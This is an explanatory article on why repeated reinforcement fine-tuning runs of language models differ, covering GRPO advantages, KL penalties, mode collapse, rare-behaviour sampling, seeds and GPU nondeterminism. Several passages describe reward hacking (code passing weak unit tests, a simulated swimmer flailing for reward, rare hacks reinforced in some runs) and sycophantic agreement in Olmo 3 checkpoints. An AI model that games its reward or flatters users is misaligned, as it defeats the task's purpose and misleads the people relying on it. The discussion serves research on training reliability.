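# Run-to-run variation when reinforcement learning fine-tunes pretrained language models

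## What reinforcement fine-tuning does and what can differ between two runs

Reinforcement fine-tuning is a late stage in building AI systems such as chat assistants and coding agents. A developer takes a language model already trained on a large body of text, has it answer prompts, scores the answers, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. Several parts of this process are random, including the order of the prompts and the choice of words in each answer, so a developer who repeats the same training from the same model will normally end up with different weights (the numbers that make up a neural network). Run-to-run variation means any resulting differences in how the two models score and behave.

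### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

In pretraining, the first stage, a network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of text. The resulting base model can continue almost any document but doesn't reliably answer questions. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a recent case in unusual detail, because the Allen Institute for AI, which built the models, publishes its data and intermediate models as well as the final ones. The Olmo 3 base models trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, then on 100 billion tokens richer in mathematics, code and instructions, then on a shorter stretch of long documents.

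Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next and trains the model to imitate example answers. Many developers add direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of responses and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse. Reinforcement learning usually comes after that. In this stage the model produces the text it learns from, whereas the text used in SFT and DPO normally exists before training starts. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, and they call each response it samples a rollout.

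The reward can come from people or from a program. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe the classic method for using rewards from people, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers for SFT and then ranked four to nine model responses to each prompt. A second network, the reward model, learned from those rankings to score a response with a single number, and the policy trained to raise that score on about 31,000 prompts. People preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-weight model's answers to those of the original 175-billion-weight GPT-3.

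*Tulu 3* (2024) named the second kind reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLVR keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a function that checks the output, for example by comparing it with the known answer to a mathematics problem or by running unit tests on code.

Both kinds of reward are open to reward hacking, where a model earns reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. A reward model makes errors, and training pushes the policy towards responses that the reward model overrates. The company DeepSeek gave this as its reason for using only rule-based rewards on reasoning tasks in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It later added preference-based rewards to make the model more helpful, but only for the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because it had found that more steps with them could lead to hacking. Programs that assign rewards also have gaps, so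 code may pass a weak unit test without working.

The order of the stages varies. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares models before and after post-training (everything that follows pretraining). One of them, Apertus 1.5, was trained with reinforcement learning between SFT and DPO. The paper also covers several lines of training that start from the same Olmo 3 base model, one of which, RL-Zero, skips SFT. "The same starting model" can therefore mean a raw base model or one that has already been through several stages of post-training, which can affect its later behavior. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often Olmo 3 checkpoints agree sycophantically with a user. The rate more than doubled at the DPO stage, and the increase persisted through RLVR. If two reinforcement learning runs both produce a sycophantic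 model, the habit may have come from their starting model.

Many runs commonly start from the same model because repeating fine-tuning takes far less time than training another base model. For the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 Think, Ettinger and colleagues report about 47 days for the base model and about nine for all later stages, including roughly five for the final reinforcement learning runs.

### One step of GRPO

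Much of the evidence on language models comes from runs that use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), needs an extra network, often about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected reward on a given prompt. GRPO drops that network. It samples several rollouts for the same prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on these methods, stresses that the advantage, which determines whether training makes a rollout more or less likely and how strongly, then depends entirely on how that rollout compares with the others in its group.

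Suppose the prompt is a math problem and the policy samples four rollouts, two of which reach the right answer. The checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5. The advantage of each rollout is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation.

| Rollout | Answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage | Probability of its tokens |
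|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | 1 | +0.5 | +1 | pushed up |
| B | correct | 1 | +0.5 | +1 | pushed up |
| C | wrong | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | pushed down |
| D | wrong | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | pushed down |

Every token in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage. The update then changes the weights so that the tokens of A and B become more probable in their context and those of C and D less probable. Clipping and a KL penalty limit the change. Clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability much beyond set limits around its old value. *WildTrace* (2026), which trained Olmo 3 with groups of eight, set those limits at 20% below and 27.2% above the old value, so raising the probability of a token in a correct rollout by more than 27.2% doesn't improve the objective further. The KL penalty, which some recipes leave out, lowers the objective as the policy moves away from a reference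 model, usually its own starting point.

The checker scores only the final answer, so GRPO does not distinguish useful reasoning steps from mannerisms. If A and B both happen to open with the same odd phrase, training makes that phrase more likely, along with the algebra.

Chance also affects how much the policy can learn from a prompt. If only one of the four rollouts had been correct, its advantage would have been about +1.73 and that of each wrong one about −0.58. If all four had been correct, or all four wrong, every advantage would have been zero and the policy would have learned nothing from the prompt. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that the developers of Olmo 3 removed prompts in advance if the model already answered them correctly too often to give a useful signal. Hard prompts can also give no signal. If the policy solves a problem 10% of the time, a group of four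 contains no correct rollout in about 66% of cases, and a group of 16 in about 19%. One run may therefore reinforce a rare solution in its first hour while another run, with identical settings, does not sample it until much later. From then on the two policies produce different rollouts and learn from different data. Whether the gap between them widens or closes has to be measured.

### What the seed changes, and two ways to measure movement

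A recipe is everything the developer chooses for a training run: data, reward, algorithm, settings and length. Ettinger and colleagues tried four learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the weights) for SFT. Each learning rate made a different recipe, so the differences between those models do not count as run-to-run variation. The seed is the number that starts the random generators within a run. *WinDOM* (2026) trained small models to locate items on a computer screen. In three GRPO runs, the seed determined which 8,000 prompts were used, their order, and the sampling of rollouts. The runs started from byte-identical checkpoints.

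A fixed seed does not guarantee an identical result. *Decoupling Perception from Description* (2026), a study of language models for time-series data, used seed 42 throughout but did not force reproducible arithmetic on its GPUs. It warns that a new run on another system might not give the same weights.

Entropy and KL divergence are often used to describe how training changes a policy. Entropy measures how spread out the policy's responses are. It is high when many responses are about equally likely and zero when the policy always gives the same one. KL divergence measures how far the trained policy's distribution over responses is from the original policy's. It is the average, over responses sampled from the trained policy, of the logarithm of the ratio of each response's trained probability to its original probability. If a prompt has only two possible responses, each with a probability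 of 50% before training, the entropy is 0.69 in natural-logarithm units. If training shifts the split to 90/10, entropy falls to 0.33 and the KL divergence from the original policy is 0.37.

A second run that shifted to 10/90 would have the same entropy and the same distance from the start but favour the opposite response, so matching on both measures doesn't show that two runs changed the model in the same way.

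### Agents that learned from scratch

Before language models, most work on deep reinforcement learning started from random weights, and the seed made a large difference. The standard reference is *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017). It tested four algorithms, including PPO and its forerunner Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), on simulated bodies that earn reward for moving forward. The policies were small networks, by default with two hidden layers of 64 units each.

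In their best-known experiment, they trained TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with the same settings but different seeds. They split the runs into two sets of five and averaged each set. The two average learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. A t-test, averaged over the course of training, gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016. A reader who took the higher curve for a new method and the lower one for an old method would have wrongly concluded that the new method was better.

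That p-value needs some care because ten runs can be divided into two sets of five in 126 ways, and some of those splits will look lopsided by chance. An earlier workshop paper by several of the same researchers, *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017), tested whether such a misleading split was possible at all and found that it was on the same task. This does not show that a typical split would mislead. Misleading splits were still a practical concern, because the workshop paper also noted that several known codebases contained routines to search for the best seed. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) pointed out that all the papers Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer, as did Henderson and colleagues themselves.

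The intervals that Henderson and colleagues computed from sets of five runs better show the size of the effect. On HalfCheetah, PPO had a mean return (total reward per episode) of 3,043, with a 95% interval for the mean from 1,920 to 4,165. On Hopper, a one-legged figure, TRPO had a mean of 2,965 and a much narrower interval, from 2,854 to 3,076. The spread varied with the task and the algorithm, so even then no single figure could have described the effect of the seed.

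The same paper describes a different problem in a swimming task, where an agent could collect a return of about 130 by curling up and flailing instead of swimming. The learning curve looked like progress, and the flailing was visible only in a video of the agent.

The experiments don't show which source of randomness caused the differences between runs, because a single global seed sets the initial weights, the agent's exploratory actions and any randomness in the simulator. *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) called the seed result perhaps the most shocking in the earlier paper, and set out to isolate individual sources for this reason.

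### The same start for every run

Fine-tuning a language model removes one of these ingredients, the random starting network. Agents that learn from scratch start as different random networks and at first act mostly at random, so chance events early in training can strongly affect what they learn. Two runs from the same pretrained model start as the same network, which is already competent. The base model in *DeepSeek-R1* solved 15.6% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition before reinforcement learning and 77.9% after it. Some base models are not competent enough to start from, however. *WinDOM* applied GRPO directly to a base model with two billion weights; badly formatted answers dominated the early reward, and accuracy never passed 30%.

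Runs that start from the same good model can be expected to stay close together. Each update is small, the KL penalty (where the recipe has one) pulls every run back towards the same model, and responses that the base model almost never produces rarely appear in any run's rollouts. But these constraints are weaker in long training. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the version without SFT, for 10,400 steps of 512 rollouts each, so two runs could diverge at any of more than five million samples. It also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so after the first 400 steps the penalty tied the policy to a recent version of itself instead of the base model.

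Does starting from the same pretrained model remove the variation that Henderson and colleagues found, or does the variation remain without showing up in test scores? Some writers on the dangers of advanced AI treat training as a draw from a wide range of possible minds, many of which would perform equally well in training but pursue different goals afterwards. If repeated runs from one base model reliably produce nearly the same model, that range is narrower than these writers assume, at least for a given base model and training recipe. If they do not, good behaviour in one trained model is weak evidence about how the next will behave.

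## Predicting from the training objective how far runs should differ

If only one policy maximises the training objective, any two runs that reach it will match, whatever their seeds. If many policies tie for the maximum, chance can determine where each run ends. A KL penalty gives the objective a single maximum. Without the penalty, many policies usually tie when a checker gives every correct answer a reward of 1.

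### The one best policy under a KL penalty

Take a single prompt. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives response y, π(y) the probability under the policy in training, and r(y) the reward. The penalised objective is

J(π) = average reward under π − β · KL(π, π₀)

The number β sets how much extra reward a given departure from the starting model has to bring. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the policy that maximises J as

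π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each response keeps its starting probability, multiplied by a factor that depends only on its reward.

The proof takes two lines. Rearranging the formula gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. Putting this into J makes the π₀ terms cancel and leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π, π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so J reaches its maximum only at π*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) states this last step explicitly, and *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) calls π* the unique optimizer.

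Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule. The starting model is the prior, the reward provides the evidence, and π* is the posterior. The same prior and evidence give the same posterior, so two runs with the same starting model, reward and β reach the same policy if both optimise fully.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. A and B are correct and get a reward of 1, while C is wrong and gets 0. The starting model gives them probabilities of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.60. With β = 0.5, the factor is exp(2), about 7.39, for a correct response and 1 for the wrong one. Multiplying each probability by its factor gives 2.22, 0.74 and 0.60, and dividing by their sum, 3.56, gives optimal probabilities of about 0.62, 0.21 and 0.17. A is still three times as likely as B, as it was before training. Changing β changes C's probability but not the ratio of A to B, because A and B have the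 same reward.

The formula determines the best response probabilities only for prompts in the training data, because training averages reward and penalty over those prompts. Two optimal policies can therefore differ on a prompt that neither run used. The formula also assumes the plain objective above. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which in effect rescales the reward relative to the penalty by an amount that changes with accuracy, so the proof of uniqueness, as it stands, does not apply to GRPO.

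### How much a small β weakens the prediction

Real runs stop somewhat short of the optimum. The second line of the proof shows that if a policy's objective falls short of the maximum by some amount, its KL divergence from π* is that amount divided by β. With β = 0.5, a shortfall of 0.01 means a divergence of 0.02, so no response's probability can differ from its probability under π* by more than 10 percentage points. With β = 0.001, the same shortfall means a divergence of 10, which is large enough for a policy to always give one response that π* assigns a probability of one in 22,000.

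The smaller value is realistic. *ARMOR* (2026), a paper on stabilising this kind of training, reports that DeepSeek-R1 used β = 0.001. The table below gives scores for several policies in the three-response example at both values of β.

| Policy | A | B | C | Objective at β = 0.5 | Objective at β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.400 | 0.4000 |
| Optimum for β = 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.634 | 0.8309 |
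| Only correct answers, 3 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.542 | 0.9991 |
| Always A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.398 | 0.9988 |
| Always B | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.151 | 0.9977 |

At β = 0.5, a run that always answered B would score far below the optimum, and further training would pull it back. At β = 0.001, the best policy is effectively the 3-to-1 split, but it beats "always B" by only 0.0014, a difference easily hidden by the randomness in sampled rewards. Although the optimum is still unique, runs can finish far apart and still score very close to it. The last three policies in the table would also score the same on a test of accuracy.

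### Whether the penalty preserves alternatives

Researchers disagree about how the penalty affects the variety of a model's responses. Korbak and colleagues credit it with preventing collapse. They note that without it the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-reward response, or on several if they tie, while with it the model can keep its original fluency and diversity. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) goes further, with a proof that the penalty rules out collapse, because the optimum assigns a nonzero probability to every response the starting model could give.

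GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue nearly the opposite using the same formula. A response's probability at the optimum grows exponentially with its reward, so small differences in reward become large differences in probability when β is small. A reward advantage of 0.01 multiplies a response's probability relative to another's by 1.02 at β = 0.5, and by about 22,000 at β = 0.001. Responses with equal rewards keep their starting ratio, so a correct response that was rare at the start stays rare relative to common correct ones. A model that has lost its variety may therefore have optimised its objective correctly. GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the objective instead of the optimiser, with a method called MARA that raises the reward of good responses the starting model rarely gives.

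Both sides have the mathematics right, but the proof in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* guarantees little in practice, because a response's probability can be nonzero and still far too small for it ever to be sampled. GX-Chen and colleagues' argument about equal rewards also needs a qualification. If the starting model splits its probability 3 to 1 between two correct answers, the optimum keeps that ratio and does not collapse onto one of them. The optimum has a single peak only if the starting model already strongly favoured one correct response. That may well be common for long responses, where the probabilities of two solutions can differ by many orders of magnitude.

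A second dispute is about the direction of the divergence. The usual penalty, KL(π, π₀), averages over what the trained policy samples. *ARMOR* points out that it penalises a policy for giving responses that are unlikely under the reference model, but not for dropping responses that the reference model would give. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) describes this form as mode-seeking and calls the neglect of other divergences a surprising oversight. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that the reversed form also tends to concentrate the target when β is low and rewards are equal, so switching direction is not enough. They consider the strength of the penalty and how rewards compare with starting probabilities more important.

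Most of this literature, though, is about variety within one model's responses, not variation between models. If two runs each collapse onto a single response, neither has any variety left, but they agree completely if it is the same response and disagree completely if it isn't. Predicting variation between runs therefore requires knowing which response a run will collapse onto and whether another run would collapse onto the same one.

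### Small leads and broken ties without a penalty

When a recipe drops the penalty, the objective no longer has a single best policy. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, prove that every policy that gives only correct answers achieves the maximum, however it divides its probability among them. How a trained policy divides its probability then depends on the path that training takes.

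For the same three responses, training makes A even more likely relative to B, although both are equally correct. The policy turns a score for each response, called a logit, into probabilities. An expected policy-gradient step of size 1 changes each logit by the response's probability times its advantage, which here is its reward minus the average reward of 0.40. A's logit rises by 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18 and B's by only 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.06, because the policy samples B less often. The gap between the logits grows by 0.12, which multiplies the ratio of A's probability to B's by exp(0.12), or about 1.13, and raises it from 3 to 1 to about 3.4 to 1.

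*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) states this as a general law. The logarithm of the ratio of two outcomes' probabilities changes at a rate equal to the first outcome's probability times its advantage, minus the same product for the second. Applying this law in small steps gives a ratio of A to B of about 8 when C's probability has fallen to 10%, and about 24 when it has fallen to 1%. Under a KL penalty, the ratio at the optimum would still be 3.

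With rewards of 0 and 1, the advantage of a correct response equals the probability of a wrong one, so the updates shrink as the policy improves and the ratio grows more and more slowly. Sinha and colleagues describe the growth as exponential and the collapse as inevitable, which overstates the speed in this case. A run that stops at 90% accuracy on a prompt may still produce B fairly often.

If responses A and B start out equally likely, the expected step leaves their ratio unchanged. But each actual step uses only a handful of samples, which rarely split evenly. Eight correct rollouts divided between two equally likely responses split four and four only 27% of the time. The response with more samples gets the larger update, which makes it more likely in the next batch. Lochab and colleagues compare this to a Pólya urn, where each ball drawn is returned along with another of the same colour.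 If the urn starts with one red and one blue ball, the share of red is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 1. Policy-gradient training amplifies an early lead more than the urn does, because the expected share of red stays at its starting value, whereas a response that gets ahead in training is expected to gain more.

Lochab and colleagues also ran the process in a toy setting with 20 possible outputs, three of them correct, and no KL penalty. They trained with GRPO for 300 steps from three starting points, with five seeds for each.

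| Starting split among the three correct outputs | Which output dominated at the end |
|---|---|
| 33%, 33%, 33% | the first in three runs, the second in one, the third in one |
| 41%, 32%, 27% | the first in all five runs |
| 57%, 29%, 14% | the first in all five runs |

Each of the 15 runs concentrated on a single output. The repeats agreed when one output had a modest initial lead, but without a lead the winner was arbitrary. Lochab and colleagues call the outcome deterministic when one output leads at the start, but five runs are too few to establish that. An output that won only 55% of the time would still win all five runs in about one in 20 such experiments. The toy policy also has an independent logit for each output, whereas a language model shares its weights across all prompts and responses, so training on one prompt can break a tie on another.

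Some evidence suggests that the same drift occurs in language models. Lochab and colleagues modified GRPO to give more weight to correct answers that the policy rarely produces. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B trained this way solved 73.2% of problems at least once in 64 attempts, compared with 68.4% for ordinary GRPO. Single-attempt accuracy was nearly the same (33.9% and 34.1%). The modified objective again has a single maximum, an even split over all correct answers, so in principle the change also removes the arbitrary choice of which correct answer comes to dominate.

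Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that reinforcement learning on a model's own rollouts is biased, among all the policies that solve a new task, towards those with the smallest KL divergence from the original model. This seems hard to reconcile with runaway ratios. In the three-response example, the closest policy that is always correct is the 3-to-1 split, at a divergence of 0.92, and the drift towards A leads away from it. But "always A" is only a little further off, at 1.20, while "always B", where supervised fine-tuning on examples that all used B would head, is at 2.30. Shenfeld and colleagues were comparing reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning can stay much closer to the original model than that without finding the closest solution exactly. For repeated runs, their result and the drift towards the leader both suggest that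 where the base model clearly favours one correct response, the runs should favour it too.

Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, try to extend the argument from single responses to strategies, which they define as groups of rollouts that training tends to reinforce or suppress together. They prove that, under assumptions about learning rate, clipping and response length, GRPO and two of its variants will with high probability move nearly all of a prompt's probability onto one strategy, as long as accuracy stays above zero and below 100%. They expect occasional runs to escape this concentration. The theorem doesn't identify the winning strategy, so repeated runs could favor the same strategy or different ones. A further theorem shows that a fixed KL penalty fails to prevent concentration when the reward gap between the best and second-best strategies is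 large relative to the penalty's coefficient, β. This theorem doesn't apply when the strategies are tied, because the gap is then zero.

### When rare behaviours separate runs

All of the above assumes that a run samples the relevant responses, but whether it samples rare behaviours may depend on chance. If a behaviour has probability p in each rollout, the chance that it appears at least once in N independent rollouts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The table uses p = 10⁻⁶.

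| Rollouts (N) | Expected appearances (Np) | Chance that a run samples it | Chance that only one of two runs does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 10% | 17% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% | 47% |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | nearly 100% | below 0.01% |

Two short runs will probably agree because neither finds the behaviour, and two very long runs will agree because both do. Two runs are most likely to differ when Np, the expected number of times a run samples the behaviour, is about 0.69, which gives each run an even chance of finding it.

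Which behaviours runs disagree on most depends on the number of rollouts. Lochab and colleagues made two passes over 10,000 problems with eight rollouts per problem, for a total of 160,000. At that size, disagreement peaks for behaviours with a probability of about one in 230,000. For R1-Zero, with about 5.3 million rollouts, the peak is at about one in 7.7 million. Longer training should therefore make runs agree more on some behaviours, while rarer ones may begin to differ between runs.

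In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) study the same problem after release, when a model that looked safe in a small test may fail somewhere among billions of requests. They estimate how likely each query is to produce a given behaviour, and find that the largest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries. This let them forecast for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they tested. A developer could in principle use similar estimates on a base model to see which behaviours lie near Np = 1 for a planned run, but the estimates would soon go out of date because p changes as the policy trains.

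A behaviour often has to appear more than once to become established, and it has to receive a higher reward than the other rollouts in its group. A behaviour that gives the only success in a group of 16 has an advantage of +3.87, compared with +0.26 for each success when 15 of the 16 succeed. Rare tricks that work where intended solutions fail are therefore reinforced unusually strongly, which is one reason some reward hacks may appear in only some runs.

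A rare behaviour can fade even after an update makes it much more likely. Suppose one appearance makes a one-in-a-million behaviour ten times as likely. At 512 rollouts per step, the next appearance is still about 195 steps away on average, and updates that favour other responses can lower its probability in the meantime. Lochab and colleagues show that a response much rarer than one in K, where K is the number of rollouts per prompt, usually contributes nothing to an update and loses probability as others gain. Whether the finished model shows the behaviour depends on whether the run samples it often enough, and at short enough intervals, for the gains to build on each other. The discovery formula gives only an upper limit on the probability of that happening.

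A KL penalty does not remove this source of variation. In *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) model a penalised run in which only correct responses sampled from the base model are rewarded. They prove that correct responses with higher probability under the base model are more likely to gain from training, because they are more likely to be sampled. If a run at β = 0.5 never samples B, it behaves as though B had a reward of 0. Its optimum is then about 0.76 for A, 0.03 for B and 0.21 for C, which makes A 22 times as likely as B. If a second run does sample B, A is only 3 times as likely as B at its optimum. The two runs can therefore differ even if both optimise perfectly, because they have in effect trained on different rewards.

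### What else breaks the agreement

The formula for π* describes only the end of training. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the Bayesian account doesn't yet explain why an earlier study of RLHF found that reward rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence during training. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that an explicit KL penalty often changes little in practice compared with stopping at a chosen KL divergence. Stopping this way fixes the distance from the starting model but not the direction, so it doesn't guarantee that two runs end with the same policy.

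In theory the penalty counts every possible response, but training estimates it only from the responses the policy samples. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026), which studies image generators, points out that once a policy stops sampling some kind of output, neither the reward nor the penalty gives any signal about it. A run that stops sampling response B by chance may therefore never recover it, even though the optimum includes B.

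**Limited model capacity.** The objective has one maximum when training can set the probability of every response freely. A network can't do that, and Korbak and colleagues note that π* may lie outside the set of distributions the model can represent. The best policies available are then those in the set with the smallest divergence from π*, and there may be more than one. If π* has two equally tall peaks and the model can represent only one at a time, both choices are equally good, and two runs can settle on different ones. Even when there is a single best policy, gradient descent on the weights may stop at a local optimum.

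**Different reward models.** A program that checks answers gives every run the same rewards, but in RLHF, a developer who retrains the reward model between runs changes the target. The reward models can be expected to differ somewhat because the rankings behind them are noisy. Korbak and colleagues cite a 72% agreement rate among the people who ranked responses for InstructGPT. The formula divides any difference in reward by β before exponentiating it. Suppose one reward model gives A and B a reward of 1 each, and another gives A 1 and B 0.9. At β = 0.5, the ratios of A to B at their optima are 3 to 1 and 3.7 to 1. At β = 0.05, the second ratio becomes 22 to 1.

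Replacing the reference model during training, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero, splits a run into rounds. If each round reached the optimum, m rounds would multiply the starting probabilities by exp(r/β) m times, which is the same as a single round with β divided by m. R1-Zero had 26 such rounds, so the penalty would be 26 times weaker than its stated value, but the ratio between the probabilities of equally rewarded responses would stay the same. If a round stops short of the optimum, any chance differences the run has picked up become part of its new reference model, and the penalty then helps preserve them.

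## Deciding what counts as a repeat of the same run

The proof that a KL penalty leaves one best policy assumes a fixed starting model, reward and β. In practice, repeated runs keep some parts of training fixed and change others, so "three runs" can describe quite different experiments. To interpret a figure for run-to-run variation, readers need to know which stages the developer reran. The table lists the kinds of repeat from narrowest to widest.

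| What the developer repeats | What can differ between runs | What agreement shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, with the same seed and hardware | Rounding and timing | Numerical noise doesn't change the result | Whether other prompts or rollouts would |
| Reinforcement learning, with a new seed from the same checkpoint | Also the order of prompts and the sampled rollouts | The result doesn't depend on luck in this stage | Whether another checkpoint would lead to the same result |
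| The reward model and reinforcement learning | Also the reward model's errors | The result doesn't come from one reward model's errors | Whether it comes from the supervised stage |
| The supervised stage and everything after it | Also the model that reinforcement learning starts from | The recipe reliably gives this result from this base model | Whether it would from another base model |
| Pretraining and everything after it | Every random choice in the pipeline | The whole pipeline reliably gives this result | Whether other data or settings would |

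The third row applies only to RLHF and similar methods, where a developer can retrain the reward model on the same human rankings or collect new ones. Only collecting new rankings tests whether the result depends on who did the ranking and how they happened to judge.

If two runs from the same checkpoint behave differently, that is enough to show that the recipe is unreliable, without repeating earlier stages of training. When the base models were also trained separately, a difference in behavior could come from any stage.

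Repeating more stages of training takes longer. Based on the timings for Olmo 3 Think, repeating everything from pretraining onwards would take about 11 times as long as repeating only the final reinforcement learning runs.

### What a new seed changes

The three GRPO runs in *WinDOM* started from the same checkpoint and used seeds 42, 123 and 2024. Each seed determined the order of the prompts, the sampling of rollouts, and which 8,000 prompts the run drew from a training set of about 45,000. Two independent draws of that size share only about 1,400 prompts on average, so changing the seed replaced most of the training data. The three runs count as repeats if the recipe is to train on any 8,000 randomly drawn prompts, but not if it specifies which 8,000 to use.

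In this case the extra variation makes the agreement more impressive. Accuracy differed by at most 0.9 percentage points on test images from the same source as the training data, and by 0.6 and 0.4 points on two outside benchmarks. If the runs had differed widely, the experiment could not have shown whether the choice of prompts, their order or the sampling was responsible. With separate seeds for the three, a developer could change one at a time.

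The starting checkpoint mattered more than the seed. Starting GRPO from step 900 of the supervised stage instead of step 100 raised accuracy on the first test from 76.5% to 79.7% but lowered the average on three outside benchmarks from 66.3% to 64.4%.

What the main seed controls varies between training programs. *Decoupling Perception from Description* used a base seed of 42, but the component that distributed supervised examples to two GPUs had its own seed, 0, so changing only the base seed would not have changed the order of those examples. When a GRPO run resumed after an interruption, the program also restored the saved state of each random number generator. Without that step, a resumed run can draw different random numbers from an uninterrupted run with the same seed.

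Some recipes also add randomly initialized weights, which fine-tuning otherwise avoids by starting from a pretrained network. LoRA, for example, freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, some of which start at random values. In *The learner who does not learn* (2026), the developers did not fix the training seed that determines these values, and they trained each version once. The paper acknowledges that this gives no estimate of run-to-run variance.

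### Several seeds from one shared start

Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model to judge whether it could answer a question before answering it. They repeated the two supervised stages of training with four seeds, then ran reinforcement learning with three seeds from a single supervised checkpoint.

| Stage repeated | Accuracy of each run on 1,000 held-out questions | Standard deviation |
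|---|---|---|
| Supervised stages, four seeds | 69.9%, 66.5%, 67.0%, 66.5% | 1.6 points |
| Reinforcement learning, three seeds from one start | 69.2%, 67.7%, 67.2% | 1.0 point |

Fu and colleagues warn that the second row depends on the shared starting checkpoint and does not measure seed variation across the full pipeline. That checkpoint had the same scores as the most accurate of the four supervised runs, so all three reinforcement learning runs seem to have started from an unusually good one by chance. Nobody knows what accuracy they would have reached from one of the 66.5% checkpoints.

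A standard result in statistics, the law of total variance, shows what is missing:

variance of the whole pipeline = average variance among runs from the same start + variance among the average results of different starts

Runs that start from the same checkpoint estimate only the variation from reinforcement learning, and only for that checkpoint. If reinforcement learning passed on the differences between supervised runs unchanged, the standard deviation for the whole pipeline would be √(1.0² + 1.6²), or about 1.9 points, nearly twice the 1.0 points for reinforcement learning alone. But reinforcement learning could also shrink or enlarge those differences, and both standard deviations are rough because each comes from only three or four runs. Running reinforcement learning with two seeds from each of several supervised checkpoints would make it possible to estimate both sources of variation.

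### Why the same seed can give different models

Computers store most numbers to a limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of addition can change a sum. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A GPU splits the long sums in a neural network into groups, and different groupings can give different totals.

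In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab argued that changes in server load can make a model's output unrepeatable. A server handles many requests in one batch, and its kernels (the small programs that run on the GPU) group their additions differently for different batch sizes. As the load changes, the same prompt can therefore get a slightly different calculation each time. A common explanation is that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order, but the company argued that this is mostly wrong for generating text. The calculation of next-token probabilities rarely uses operations that depend on which processor finishes first, and it returns the same bits if everything sent to the server is the same.

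To measure the effect, the company sent Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. It set the temperature to 0, which removes deliberate randomness by making the model always choose its most probable token. The model still produced 80 different responses, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the company used batch-invariant kernels, which give a request the same result whatever else is in the batch, all 1,000 responses were the same.

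Server load can also change final answers. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, gave a 30-billion-parameter model 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of server load, again at temperature 0. The wording changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33. They also found that batch-invariant kernels are not enough to prevent these changes if the serving software still chooses between kernels according to the batch, because two kernels can round the same sum differently.

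**Updating the weights.** The order in which processors finish matters more when updating weights than when generating text. According to Thinking Machines Lab, avoiding order-dependent additions significantly slows one widely used operation, the backward pass of the attention program FlashAttention. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a later DeepSeek model, traces most nondeterminism in training to the order in which additions accumulate.

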